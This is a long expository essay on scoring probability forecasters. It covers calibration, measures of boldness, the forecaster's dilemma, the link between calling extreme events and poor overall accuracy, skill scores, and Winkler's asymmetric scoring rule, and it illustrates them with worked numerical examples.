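The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that calibration is a poor standard for choosing between forecasters. He also thought it useless to correct someone's future forecasts using her calibration curve without considering how the questions are connected. For example, using Alexander's 2020 record to correct his future 80% forecasts to 64% would make sense if he habitually overestimates the probability of such events, but much less sense if he misjudged the length of one lockdown.

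Another complaint concerns long-run calibration and rests on a theorem that Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). If a forecaster's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and she revises them by those laws as each outcome comes in, she has to be practically certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run, however foolish her starting assumptions were. Dawid regarded this as destructive for the theory of coherence, because such a forecaster can't take seriously the possibility that experience will show her to be miscalibrated. Seidenfeld argues that two coherent forecasters who disagree will each be sure of their own long-run calibration, so appealing to it gives neither a reason to change her mind.

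He found a worse problem in the short run, when judging people by calibration encourages them to misreport. Suppose a forecaster has said 50% nine times and four of the events happened. She thinks a tenth event is 90% likely. If she says 90%, that forecast will be in a group of its own, and her expected calibration error over the ten questions is about 0.012. If she says 50%, there is a 90% chance that the 50% group finishes at exactly five out of ten, and her expected error is only 0.001. So she does best by withholding what she knows about the tenth event and treating it as one more item in a large, predictable class. The Brier score favors the honest forecast, with an expected penalty of 0.09 for saying 90% and 0.25 for saying 50%.

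Murphy's split explains the difference. The calibration error on its own is an improper score. Subtracting resolution, which rewards her for separating the tenth event from the other nine, restores the incentive to be honest. This seems to me a decisive reason not to rank people by their calibration curves, but the curves can still be used to diagnose a record already scored by a proper rule.

### Trading calibration for boldness

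Forecasters can easily achieve good calibration by being cautious, so some statisticians have tried to measure what forecasts lose through caution. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2023) begins with an example from ice hockey. Home teams won 53% of National Hockey League games in the 2020–21 season, so a forecaster who said 53% before every game would have been well calibrated but useless. Guthrie and Franck say she lacks boldness, which they define as the standard deviation of the stated probabilities.

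Guthrie and Franck's method spreads forecasts out as far as possible while keeping the probability that they are calibrated at or above a minimum the user chooses. It adjusts the forecasts by multiplying their log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by one number and adding another. Calibrated forecasts should need no such adjustment, so the method compares the hypothesis that the forecasts are right as they stand with the hypothesis that some adjustment would improve them, and computes the probability of the first given the outcomes. Guthrie and Franck start the two hypotheses at even odds, a choice they describe as illustrative.

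For the hockey forecasts, lowering the required probability of calibration from 99% to 95% widened the range from 26%–78% to 10%–91%. This allows a fivefold increase in the probability that the forecasts are miscalibrated, from 1% to 5%. By the method's formula, it corresponds to a fall of about 1.7 in the total log score over the season. The method also uses the results of the games to choose the adjustment, so nobody achieved the wider range with forecasts made in advance. A forecaster who believes 78% and announces 91% expects a Brier score about 0.017 worse for that game. The wider range shows how much a forecaster could exaggerate without it being detectable in the data, not how much the forecaster should have believed.

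Short records can't meet a strict requirement for the probability of calibration. With even starting odds, their approximation never puts that probability above n/(n + 1) for n questions, so reaching 99% takes at least 99 questions. For the twenty invented questions, the maximum is about 95%. B, C and D are at or just below it, and A is at about 47%. These figures are rough because the approximation is meant for large samples.

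Guthrie and Franck distinguish boldness from resolution because boldness doesn't depend on the outcomes. A and D have the same resolution, but A's forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and D's only 5. By this measure A is the boldest of the four, yet A repeated the reference rate on every question, while B, whose forecasts have no spread, departed from it by 40 points on half of them.

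## Boldness measured from a reference rate

Harth defines boldness as the distance between a forecast and the reference rate b. This fits the everyday meaning of the word better than Guthrie and Franck's measure does. Harth came to this definition after hearing clever people say that 50% forecasts are meaningless. He thought they had noticed that some 50% forecasts are unimpressive and had wrongly attributed this to the 50% figure itself.

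Harth's counterexamples use forecasts of 60% and 80%. In January 2020 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Joe Biden a 60% chance of becoming the Democratic candidate for president. Harth compares this with the chance of about 15% implied by prices on the betting exchange Betfair in March. (Betfair's price in January would have been a fairer comparison, since a reference rate should use the same information as the forecast.) By contrast, an 80% forecast that a random number from 1 to 100 will fall between 15 and 94 is unimpressive.

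### Claimed, expected and happened

Harth's proposal first requires every forecast to be worded so that its probability, p, is above the reference rate, b. Someone who gives Biden a 60% chance of winning when the market probability is 15% should write that he will win, at 60%, and not that he will lose, at 40%. Allowing only one of the two wordings prevents the coin-toss trick.

A judge then takes all the forecasts with the same stated probability and works out three totals. The sum of the p's is the number of events the forecaster claimed would happen, the sum of the b's is the number expected from common opinion, and the third total is the number that happened. In Harth's illustration, a forecaster makes 100 forecasts at 70%, so the sum of the p's is 70. The sum of the b's is 48.7, and slightly more than 70 of the events happen.

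This is good evidence that she knew something. If the reference rates were right and the questions were independent, the number of events would have a standard deviation of at most 5, so 70 is more than four standard deviations above the number expected from common opinion. Her calibration curve would show only a point near the diagonal at 70%. Someone who forecast 100 spins of a wheel with 70% of its face marked would have the same point, so the second total is needed to tell the two forecasters apart.

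Harth advises being impressed in proportion to calibration times boldness, where calibration means how closely the number of events matches the number claimed. He accepts that nobody has a list of reference rates for all possible statements, so how impressive a record looks is partly subjective. He would still rather have judges make up their own rates than ignore reference rates, because ignoring them means treating the coin and Tesla forecasts alike.

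He gives no formula for calibration. He describes boldness in passing as a "relative" difference, which could mean a ratio, but he calculates his totals by subtraction. The choice matters for rare events. Moving from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the probability by ten, but by subtraction it is a slightly smaller step than moving from 50% to 51%.

### What his readers objected to

Several readers answered that forecasting P at 50% is the same as forecasting not-P at 50%, so the wording can't make one more impressive than the other. Harth agreed about single forecasts, but pointed out that a list of n forecasts can be worded in 2ⁿ ways. Only two of those maximize the list's boldness, the one that puts every p above b and the one that puts every p below b.

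To press the point, he offered one objector $2,000 for a list of at least ten 50% forecasts that all looked very unlikely by common opinion, provided that between 40% and 60% of them came true. He could have immediately produced a list with half of the statements negated. The objector replied that his own honest 50% forecasts would look much like everyone else's, because he had no special knowledge. He also said that if Tesla's price ended between $512 and $514, he would give credit to someone who had put the chance of it ending outside that range at only 50%.

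The two were closer than they sounded, because Harth needs only a record of which side of the reference rate b each forecast was on, and the wording is just one way to keep it. Another reader suggested letting people word their forecasts naturally and separately note whether common opinion was higher or lower or, better still, give a figure for b. A judge can then count y − b for each forecast above b and b − y for each forecast below it, and the total is the same however the forecaster phrased the question.

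The same reader saw a more serious problem in letting forecasters supply b themselves. A forecaster who wants to look bold has a reason to exaggerate how far common opinion was from her own view, so a third party, such as a prediction market, should set the rate. This removes the conflict of interest, but people can still disagree about what the rate should be. When a reader raised that disagreement, Harth answered that it is part of why calibration is somewhat impressive by itself, since even knowing the sensible rate usually takes some skill.

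Others thought Harth had treated two different qualities as one. A forecaster might be very good at noticing evidence but count all of it four times over, which would make her badly calibrated but still well worth listening to. In response, Harth revised his text to say that a record's impressiveness is its calibration multiplied by its boldness. Another suggestion was to treat common opinion as a second forecaster, a "baseline predictor", and compare its log score with the first forecaster's. This method is proper and takes b into account without a separate measure of boldness.

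### The product on twenty questions

To test the product on the invented record, we need a number for calibration. The simplest choice is 1 minus the gap between the stated probability and the share of events in the group that happened.

B said 50% on all twenty questions, so it expected 10 events. The reference rates imply 6 events, 1 in the first ten questions and 5 in the others, and 9 happened. B's average boldness is therefore (10 − 6)/20 = 0.20. Its calibration factor is 1 − (0.50 − 0.45) = 0.95, and the product of the two is 0.19. D has a boldness of 0.30 and perfect calibration on the first ten questions but no boldness on the others, so its average boldness is 0.15.

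On the second ten questions, C's 45% forecasts are below the reference rate, so the rule rewords them as 55% forecasts that the events won't happen. C's forecasts then form two groups, each five points away from the observed frequency, and C loses the perfect calibration that came from pooling all twenty questions.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average boldness | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
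| Boldness × calibration | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| The same, if b is 40% on the first ten questions | 0.105 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.250 | 0.2475 | 0.245 |

B and C beat D, although D has the better Brier score and its forecasts matched the observed frequency exactly in both groups. B's extra ten points on the first ten questions add 0.05 to average boldness, while the penalty for B's miscalibration is only 0.01. Someone who has never heard of the reference rate, as B may not have, will often be far from it, and the product rewards that distance whether it comes from knowledge or ignorance.

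The third row uses a reference rate of 40% for the first ten questions, which makes D no longer bold at all. A said 10%, which now counts as giving 90% to the events not happening when common opinion gave 60%. A comes first despite having the worst Brier score of the four.

### Two consequences of the definitions

Harth does not draw either of the following conclusions, but both follow from his definitions in a few lines.

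Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated in every group. The number of events she claimed then equals the number that happened, so her total boldness, which is claimed minus expected, equals

events that happened − events expected at the reference rates.

The total depends on her probabilities only through which side of b she chose on each question, because that fixed the wording. It equals what she would have earned by paying b on each question for a ticket that pays 1 if the event as she worded it happens. She buys one ticket whether she thinks the right figure is slightly above b or far above it.

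Two forecasters answer twenty new questions, each with a reference rate of 10%. Two of the first ten events happen, and six of the second ten. The first forecaster says 20% for the first group and 60% for the second. The other can't tell the groups apart and says 40% throughout. Both are perfectly calibrated. Both forecast 8 events in total, where the reference rate implies 2, and both have a total boldness of 6. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.20 and the second's is 0.24. Only the first forecaster's probabilities would help a user who could protect against just ten of the events choose which ten.

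The other consequence concerns honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that events of a certain kind have a 30% chance, that she is right, and that b is 10%. If she reports p, at or above 30%, over many such questions, her boldness is p − 0.1 and her calibration factor is 1 − (p − 0.3), so the product is

(p − 0.1)(1.3 − p).

The product is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 1.3 and highest halfway between them, at p = 0.7. It is not a proper score, because the forecaster scores 0.36 by reporting 70% and only 0.20 by reporting her actual belief of 30%. For a belief q at or above the reference rate b, the best report is (1 + b + q)/2, or 100% if that is lower.

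Under this formula, a forecaster who knows nothing beyond the reference rate (q = b) scores zero by reporting b honestly, but would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 by adding fifty percentage points to it, which is more than any of A to D scored. Someone who claims to be certain that each of a thousand fair coins will land heads, and is right about half of them, also scores 0.25.

A stricter calibration factor reduces the problem without removing it. If the factor falls to zero once the gap reaches 20 points, exaggerating still raises the score of anyone whose honest belief is less than 20 points above b, which probably covers most forecasts. If the penalty depends on the square of the gap, a small exaggeration raises the score of everyone who is on the right side of b, because the gain in boldness is proportional to the exaggeration and the loss is proportional to its square. Demanding perfect calibration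 would end the exaggeration, but the probabilities would no longer count, as in the first result.

Harth could fairly reply that he was offering a guide for people who read forecasts, that nobody would be paid by it, and that a forecaster who doesn't know about the product can't exaggerate to raise it. That answers the concern about incentives, but an improper rule can mislead the judge even when nobody is gaming it, as with Bröcker and Smith's weather models. Here it would lead her to choose B over D. The three totals are useful for checking whether the reference rates were any good, but it is a mistake to multiply them into a single mark.

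### Judging only the surprising events

Few people calculate anything like Harth's product. More often, they remember a forecast that sounded wild and came true, and don't ask what else the forecaster said. John Owen mocked this habit in a Latin epigram of 1607, in which a man is declared wise because his bad advice happened to turn out well. Jacob Bernoulli quoted the epigram in his 1713 book on probability.

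In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2017), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues examined what happens when people judge forecasts only after an extreme event. They give the example of the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

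Earthquake forecasts are especially easy to misjudge, because even a very good one gives a low probability. If a method correctly raised the chance of a large earthquake this week from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, it would have detected a hundredfold increase in danger. But anyone who looked only at the weeks with earthquakes would say that it had given a 99.9% chance of no large earthquake.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 values of a partly predictable quantity to show that the problem doesn't depend on carelessness. Each value is the sum of a signal, which accounts for a third of the variance, and noise, which accounts for the rest. The quantity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster sees the signal and reports it, which is the best possible forecast. A second always says 0. The third, whom they call the extremist, sees the signal and always adds 2.5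 to it. The table gives each forecaster's average squared error over all cases and over the highest 5%, where the quantity exceeded 1.64.

| | All cases | Highest 5% only |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the signal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always says 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's errors are about ten times as large as the best forecaster's over all cases, but he does better on the extreme ones. An extreme value usually comes from a high signal combined with a lot of high noise, and nobody can foresee the noise. In the highest 5% of cases, the quantity averages about 2.06 and the signal about 0.69, a third of that. The best forecaster is therefore too low by about 1.37 on average, while the extremist is too high by about 1.13.

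When the signal is strong enough, the best forecaster also scores best on the extreme cases, so the dilemma affects subjects that are hard to predict, where people also most want to find someone with foresight. Giving full probability distributions instead of single numbers doesn't remove the dilemma. Even then, the extremist has by far the worst average log score over all cases but the best over the highest 5%.

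For yes-or-no questions, the distortion has a simple formula. Suppose a judge uses the Brier or log score but counts a question w times as heavily if the event happens. A forecaster who believes q then gets her best expected score by reporting

wq/(wq + 1 − q).

If a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance and the judge counts events ten times as much as non-events, the forecaster's best report is 53%. If the judge ignores non-events, the best report is 100%.

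The invented record has the same problem. Four of the first ten events happened, and each of the four had a reference rate of 10%. D gave each of them 40%, four times as much as A did, so on these surprises alone D looks better than A by a factor of 4⁴ = 256. This factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability another gave. B gave each of the four events 50%, so on the same surprises it looks better than A by a factor of 5⁴ = 625 and is well ahead of D.

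But six other events in the group didn't happen. A had given each a 90% chance of not happening, while D had given 60% and B only 50%. Counting these events reduces D's advantage over A from 256 to about 22 and B's from 625 to about 18, which puts D ahead of B again. A score can give a forecaster a lot of credit for predicting a surprising event, as the log score does, as long as it also penalizes false alarms.

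Lerch and colleagues also found the effect in economic data. They compared four statistical models of quarterly growth and inflation in the United States from 1985 to mid-2011. A model that let its coefficients and the size of economic shocks change over time scored best over the whole period. When they kept only the quarters with the weakest growth, about a tenth of the total, a simpler version that held both constant scored best for growth. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models' forecasts for the current quarter appeared worse than their forecasts made four quarters ahead, which makes little sense because the shorter forecasts use more recent data. Chance may have contributed to these reversals because a tenth of the period is only about ten quarters, a limitation the simulation doesn't have.

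Their remedy is to score all the cases. Someone who cares mainly about extremes can build that emphasis into the question instead of weighting cases by their outcome. For every quarter, they can ask for the probability that growth will fall below some low threshold, and score the answer whether or not it does. These scores stay proper, and they put the extremist back in last place by a wide margin.

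These scores have their own weakness when the threshold is so extreme that nothing in the record crosses it. They then depend only on how much probability each forecaster gave to an event that never came, and the one who gave it the least wins, even if the larger figure was right. In one of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, with 100 observations drawn from a distribution prone to extreme values, raising the threshold made the test more likely to favor a forecast that underestimated them. They conclude that the weighted scores seldom detect a better forecaster more reliably than ordinary ones do. Under any scoring rule, a record without catastrophes provides little evidence of who is good at forecasting them.

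### Do people who call the big one forecast well?

The extremist in the simulation was hypothetical. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argued that real forecasters who correctly predict an extreme event tend to be worse at forecasting than their peers. They supported this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data from a survey of professional economists.

Because extreme outcomes are rare, their starting probability is low, and someone who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict one, even after a strong hint. Forecasters who overreact to hints are more likely to predict extreme outcomes, according to *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's business school, NYU Stern. They therefore make more extreme predictions that come true, along with many more that don't.

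Some made-up numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose companies launch 1,000 products and 50 become big hits. A careful forecaster names 10 future hits and is right about 6. A careless one names 200 and is right about 20. If there are equally many forecasters of both kinds and we pick a correct call at random, there is a 77% chance that a careless forecaster made it. Yet 60% of the careful forecaster's calls came true and only 10% of the other's. (The careless forecaster isn't entirely ignorant, since 10% is twice the general rate.)

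The survey data came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which asks about 50 economists every six months for forecasts of output, unemployment, inflation and other figures. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011), a *Boston Globe* article, describes the method. Denrell and Fang took the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. They compared each economist's success at calling those outcomes with their overall accuracy. The economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes were less accurate overall, and the one with the most correct extreme forecasts "had, by far, the worst forecasting record".

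One of the economists was Sung Won Sohn, who ran a bank. After visiting a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, he raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005 while others were lowering theirs. He was right, and came first in the survey that year. In the previous two years he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Keohane also reviews later forecasts by Nouriel Roubini, the economist famous for his 2006 warning of the American housing crash. In January 2009 Roubini predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year near $80. In March 2009 he said that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, and it closed the year above 1,115. These examples illustrate the point vividly, but a journalist who wants to show that a famous forecaster is often wrong can choose examples as selectively as the forecaster's admirers do.

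A post on the trading blog Daily Speculations criticizes the survey result. It gives the correlation between success at calling extremes and average error as 0.53, which would account for about 28% of the variation in error. It argues that three years is a short period and that the measure is bound to produce such a correlation, because people whose forecasts are widely scattered will both call more extremes correctly and make larger errors.

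The second complaint is largely correct, but it hardly refutes Denrell and Fang, since it describes the mechanism they had in mind. It does limit what the correlation can show. If success means the share of extreme outcomes that an economist predicted, the measure selects cases by outcome and will favour anyone who makes many extreme forecasts. The share of her extreme forecasts that came true is a better test of whether a bold economist deserves attention. The short period is a weakness because three years of half-yearly surveys give at most seven rounds. All the economists were also forecasting the same economy, so a handful of surprises may have determined who looked successful.

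Forecasters may have reasons other than poor judgment to be extreme. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, a study of the same panel of economists, cite earlier work suggesting that professionals have incentives to be more extreme than accuracy alone would justify. An economist who repeats the consensus will never be the only one who was right, much as a player just behind the leader in MacKay's football tournament couldn't win by copying him. An economist who publishes an extreme forecast to stand out might still have sensible private beliefs. The advice for someone who sees only the published number is the same whether the cause is incentives or poor judgment, because the number is too extreme in both cases.

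Success can also make later success more likely for reasons unrelated to judgment. In the *Harvard Business Review* interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) points out that a firm that has a great year through luck starts the next year with an advantage. If a founder predicts that her product will succeed and is right by luck, that success may therefore help several of her later predictions come true. This matters less for someone who forecasts interest rates, since her reputation doesn't usually affect them.

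A surprising hit can still be useful evidence. In the made-up example, a product the careful forecaster named was twelve times as likely to succeed as one picked at random. The hit is weak evidence only while we don't know how many similar calls the same person made.

### Boldness as a measure of how much a record can reveal

Boldness is still useful for a different job, which is finding the questions on which two forecasters can be told apart. Suppose one says p and another says r. The first one's advantage on the Brier score is

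(r − y)² − (p − y)² = (p − r)(2y − p − r).

If p equals r, this is zero whatever the outcome. A and D differ only on the first ten questions, so the other ten add nothing to the difference between their scores, and neither would a thousand more on which they agreed. When r is the reference rate, the first factor on the right is the boldness of the forecast, with a plus or minus sign. Its size determines how much the outcome can change the difference in scores. The second factor contains the outcome and determines which forecast scores better.

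When two forecasters' probabilities are far apart, it also takes fewer questions to tell who is better. In MacKay's example of 50% events, the savant's expected lead over a forecaster who is always off by d reaches two standard deviations after about 4/d² questions. That is 400 questions for a gap of ten percentage points, about 44 for thirty points and 25 for forty. A forecaster who is never more than five points from common opinion would need about 1,600.

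The forecast and the reference rate are both known before the question settles, so a judge can use the gap between them to choose which questions to study without running into the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch and colleagues point out that the dilemma comes from selecting cases by outcome rather than by forecast. A judge comparing Piper with the betting market could reasonably look only at the questions on which the two differed by more than twenty points, provided the judge counted all of them, including those Piper got wrong.

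## Skill scores: subtracting or dividing by a reference forecast

One of Harth's readers suggested treating common opinion as a second forecaster. The simplest way to do this is to score the reference rate b by the same rule as the forecast, and subtract. With the Brier score, a forecaster's gain on a question is

(b − y)² − (p − y)²,

which is positive if she came closer to the outcome than b did. D said 40% on the ten questions with a reference rate of 10%. D gains 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45 on each of the four events that happened and loses 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15 on each of the six that didn't, for a total of 0.9. On the other ten questions D repeated b and gained nothing. D's average gain over all twenty is therefore 0.045, against 0.0425 for C, 0.040 for B and 0 for A.

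Subtraction preserves the incentive to be honest. The forecaster can't change the first term, so the report with the best expected Brier score also has the best expected gain. Gneiting and Raftery note more generally that a proper rule stays proper when we add any function of the outcome alone. The argument requires that b not depend on her report, so it would fail if b were a market price she could move by trading.

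If she believes q and reports p, her expected gain is

(q − b)² − (p − q)².

The first term is the square of her honest boldness, and the second is the square of her exaggeration. So a proper score rewards boldness, as long as the forecaster is right about q. A forecaster who correctly believes the probability is 30% when b is 10% expects to gain 0.04 by reporting 30%. If she reports 70%, the report that maximized Harth's product, she expects to lose 0.12.

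The gain also separates the two forecasters from the previous section who tied with a total boldness of 6. The one who could tell the more likely events from the others gains 0.13 per question, and the one who said 40% for every question gains 0.09.

### When the reference rate cancels

Suppose two forecasters answer the same question with p and r. The difference between their gains is

[(b − y)² − (p − y)²] − [(b − y)² − (r − y)²] = (r − y)² − (p − y)².

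The reference rate b cancels out, so D leads B by 0.005 whether we subtract the score of A's rates, a constant 50% or any other set of numbers. Two judges who disagree about every reference rate will report different gains for D, but they will agree on the order of the four forecasters and the differences between their scores.

This stops working when the forecasters answered different questions. Suppose one person answered only the first ten questions, saying 40% each time, and another answered only the second ten, saying 50%. If the reference rates are 10% for the first ten and 50% for the second ten, the first person gains 0.09 per question and the second gains nothing. If another judge thinks the obvious rates are 40% and 70%, the first person gains nothing and the second gains 0.04 per question. The two judges pick different winners, and we can't tell from the forecasts and outcomes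 which judge is right.

People subtract anyway in such cases, because comparing raw scores is worse. After subtraction, someone who knows only the local climate gains zero in either the dry town or the rainier one. But someone who foresaw every shower would gain 0.09 in the dry town and 0.25 in the rainier one, so equal gains still don't mean equal achievements, which is the usual reason for dividing.

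### Skill as a share of perfection

A skill score is the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the greatest possible improvement. A perfect Brier score is 0, so the Brier skill score is

1 − (forecaster's average score) / (reference forecast's average score).

The skill score is 100% for a forecaster who assigned a probability of 100% to every outcome that occurred, zero for one who scored the same as the reference forecast, and negative for one who scored worse. The table gives the four forecasters' skill scores against five reference forecasts.

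| Reference forecast | Its Brier score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's rates (10%, then 50%) | 0.290 | 0 | 13.8% | 14.7% | 15.5% |
| 50% throughout | 0.250 | −16% | 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 45% throughout | 0.2475 | −17.2% | −1.0% | 0 | 1.0% |
| D's rates (40%, then 50%) | 0.245 | −18.4% | −2.0% | −1.0% | 0 |
| A random number from 0 to 1 | 0.333 (expected) | 13% | 25% | 25.8% | 26.5% |

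The order is the same in every row because we divide all four scores in a row by the same positive number. But the apparent skill changes a great deal from row to row. D could truthfully claim 26.5%, 15.5% or 2%, and a critic could truthfully reply that D has no skill.

A has positive skill against random numbers and negative skill against any of the constants. Jolliffe and Stephenson describe this pattern in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* and attribute it to propriety. They reason that, ideally, everyone who knows nothing would get the same score, including anyone who always gives the same number. But if it rains on 10% of days, a strictly proper rule must give someone who always says 10% a better expected score than someone who always says 50%. So no single score represents ignorance, and there is no unique benchmark for skill.

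They suggest asking whether a forecaster beat the best of all the unskilled forecasts. Under the Brier score, the best unskilled forecast is always a constant. For the twenty questions it is 45%, and only D beats it, by 1%. This test is demanding because nobody could have known before the questions settled that 45% would be the best constant.

The top of the scale is also a problem. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that a perfect score is usually out of reach because it requires certainty about things nobody can be certain of. If the first ten events really had a 40% chance each and the others 50%, D's forecasts were the best anyone could have made, yet their skill score against A's rates was only 15.5%. Wheatcroft would prefer to divide by the improvement that an ideal probability forecast would have made, but he concedes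 that nobody ever knows what that improvement is.

In a small record, one or two outcomes can also change the percentage a lot. If three of the first ten events had happened instead of four, D's skill against A's rates would have been 6%, and if two had happened it would have been −7%.

Dividing by the reference's score also introduces a bias, on top of the noise. Wheatcroft considers two equally accurate forecasters of a quantity, whose errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. Over N forecasts, the average difference between their squared errors is zero, but the average skill of one against the other is −2/(N − 2), or about −11% for twenty forecasts and −2% for a hundred. Whichever of the two we call the reference, the other looks worse on average. In simulations, Wheatcroft also found a bias in the skill versions of the Brier and log scores, but none in the plain differences.

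Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, are more favorable to skill scores. They argue that hardly anyone can interpret a difference of 0.005 between two average scores, whereas a user can judge from an improvement of 1% or 10% whether a new method is worth the effort. They complain, however, that people seldom report how uncertain the percentage is. In one example, they compared a model of the American economy whose parameters changed over time with a version whose parameters were constant. The first model's estimated skill relative to the second was about 15% at the shortest horizon and shrank at longer ones. After adjusting for testing many horizons at once, they found the improvement statistically significant only up to the third quarter ahead.

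### Why dividing can reward a false report

Dividing one average by another is fairly harmless, but dividing question by question isn't. Suppose we compute a separate skill score for each question,

1 − (p − y)² / (b − y)²,

and average the results. A forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, and b is 10%. The reference forecast's penalty is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so her expected skill is

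1 − 0.3(1 − p)²/0.81 − 0.7p²/0.01.

| Her report | Expected skill on the question |
|---|---|
| 30% (her belief) | −548% |
| 10% (the reference rate) | 0 |
| 0.5% | +63% |

Her best report is about 0.5%, which is below the reference rate even though her own probability is above it. Because the divisor depends on the outcome, an error counts 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. The forecaster's dilemma comes from the same distortion, but here the extra weight is on non-events, so the score rewards her for reporting too low a probability.

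Even a forecaster who agrees with the reference forecast b can raise her expected skill score by misreporting her belief. If she believes 10% but reports 0.14%, she expects a skill of 88% instead of the zero she would expect from reporting 10%. This incentive disappears only when b is 50%, because the reference penalty is then 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

On the invented record, this method gives D an average skill of −439% against A's rates, and gives A zero. A forecaster who said 0% on the first ten questions and 50% on the rest would get +25%, even though four of the events they ruled out happened.

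Murphy studied both methods in 1973, in a different paper from the one that split the Brier score. He found that the skill scores for individual forecasts and for whole collections were both improper, so they encourage forecasters to hedge by reporting something other than what they believe. The individual score could encourage a lot of hedging, while the collective score generally encouraged only a little. That amount shrank as the collection grew, and with 100 or more forecasts the collective score was approximately strictly proper.

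The example above shows why the number of forecasts matters. Suppose the forecaster has n independent questions, believes 30% on each, and has to answer them all before any settles. The reference rate is 10% throughout, and the judge divides her average score by that of the reference forecast. Her best report is then:

| Number of questions | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report for a belief of 30% | 0.5% | 15% | 26% | 29% |

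With one question, the divisor is either 0.81 or 0.01. With a hundred, it will almost certainly be near 0.25, and dividing by a number that hardly varies hardly affects which report is best. (Averaging separate skill scores never gets better in this way, because she gains by shading every single answer.)

The improvement comes more from the questions being independent than from how many there are. If a single event made a hundred questions all resolve the same way, the best report would still be 0.5%.

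Published conclusions about skill scores can look contradictory. Gneiting and Raftery call them "generally improper" and reject a 2004 paper's claim that the Brier skill score is proper. Pohle and colleagues write that skill scores give forecasters the right incentives. Jolliffe and Stephenson hold that a skill score can be proper or improper.

The three papers use different divisors. Gneiting and Raftery divide by the reference forecast's average score on the same questions, which varies with the outcomes. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that a divisor computed beforehand from other data, such as b(1 − b) with b the event frequency in earlier years, is a constant, so the score stays proper even for one question. The score becomes improper when the judge uses the event frequency in the sample itself, except in the limit of a very large sample. Pohle and colleagues define skill as a ratio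 of expected scores, so their divisor is also fixed. They treat the percentage computed from an actual record as an estimate of that ratio, and Gneiting and Raftery's warning about impropriety applies to the estimate.

So anyone paying forecasters can base the payment on the plain score or on the gain over b, then quote a skill score to describe the result. One option Murphy considered in 1973 was to use one rule to collect forecasts and another to evaluate them. He also identified standardized versions of the Brier score that are strictly proper.

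### Winkler's asymmetric rule

Under the Brier and log scores, a well-calibrated forecaster expects her worst score when she says 50%. This is awkward if the reference rate is 1%. Always saying 1% takes no skill and earns a nearly perfect score, while being able to say 50% and be right would be remarkable. Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, argued that such symmetric rules measure skill poorly and developed asymmetric rules that allow better comparisons across situations.

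Subtracting the reference score already moves the lowest point of the expected score from 50% to b. The two directions are still unequal, though. When b is 10%, a forecaster who is certain and right gains 0.81 if the event happens and only 0.01 if it doesn't. The quadratic version of Winkler's rule puts both on the same scale:

[(b − y)² − (p − y)²] / (1 − b)² if p is at or above b,

[(b − y)² − (p − y)²] / b² if p is below b.

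A forecast of b scores 0 whatever happens, and a perfect forecast scores 1. The two divisors are the same as in the improper question-by-question skill score, but the forecast, rather than the outcome, determines which one is used.

A forecaster cannot improve her expected score by reporting a probability on the wrong side of b. Suppose she believes q, which is above b, and reports p. Her expected gain before the division is (q − b)² − (p − q)². If p is below b, it is further from q than b is, so her expected gain is negative. It stays negative after division by any positive number, whereas an honest report has a positive expected gain. Among reports at or above b the divisor is constant, so the best report is q. The same reasoning applies when q is below b, so the rule is strictly proper.

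Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is 30% and b is 10%. If she says 30%, she scores 0.32/0.81 = 0.395 if the event happens and −0.08/0.81 = −0.099 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.049. If she says 0.5%, she scores −18 if the event happens and almost 1 if it doesn't, so her expected score is −4.7.

Lai and colleagues also describe the rule, but the divisor in their printed formula contains the forecast p, which looks like a misprint. With that divisor, every forecast above b would score exactly 1 if the event happened, however close to b it was.

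Winkler tested his asymmetric rule on rain forecasts that the US National Weather Service made for 20 cities between 1966 and 1983. He correlated each city's score with the average score of a forecast that always gave the city's past frequency of rain. The correlation was 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.76 for the ordinary skill score and 0.44 for the asymmetric rule. Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison for six cities from 2005 to 2009, ranging from Las Vegas, the driest, to Portland. The ordinary skill score rose steeply with the frequency of rain (slope 0.95), while Winkler's score rose much less (slope 0.12).

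Both results suggest that the asymmetric rule is less influenced by the local climate, which is what Winkler wanted. They don't prove that it measures skill correctly, because nobody knows how skill varied between the cities. Rain in a desert may be harder to forecast. Winkler's score was also much less certain in the cities where it rained on fewer than 10% of days, because dividing by a small b² magnifies the effects of luck as well as skill.

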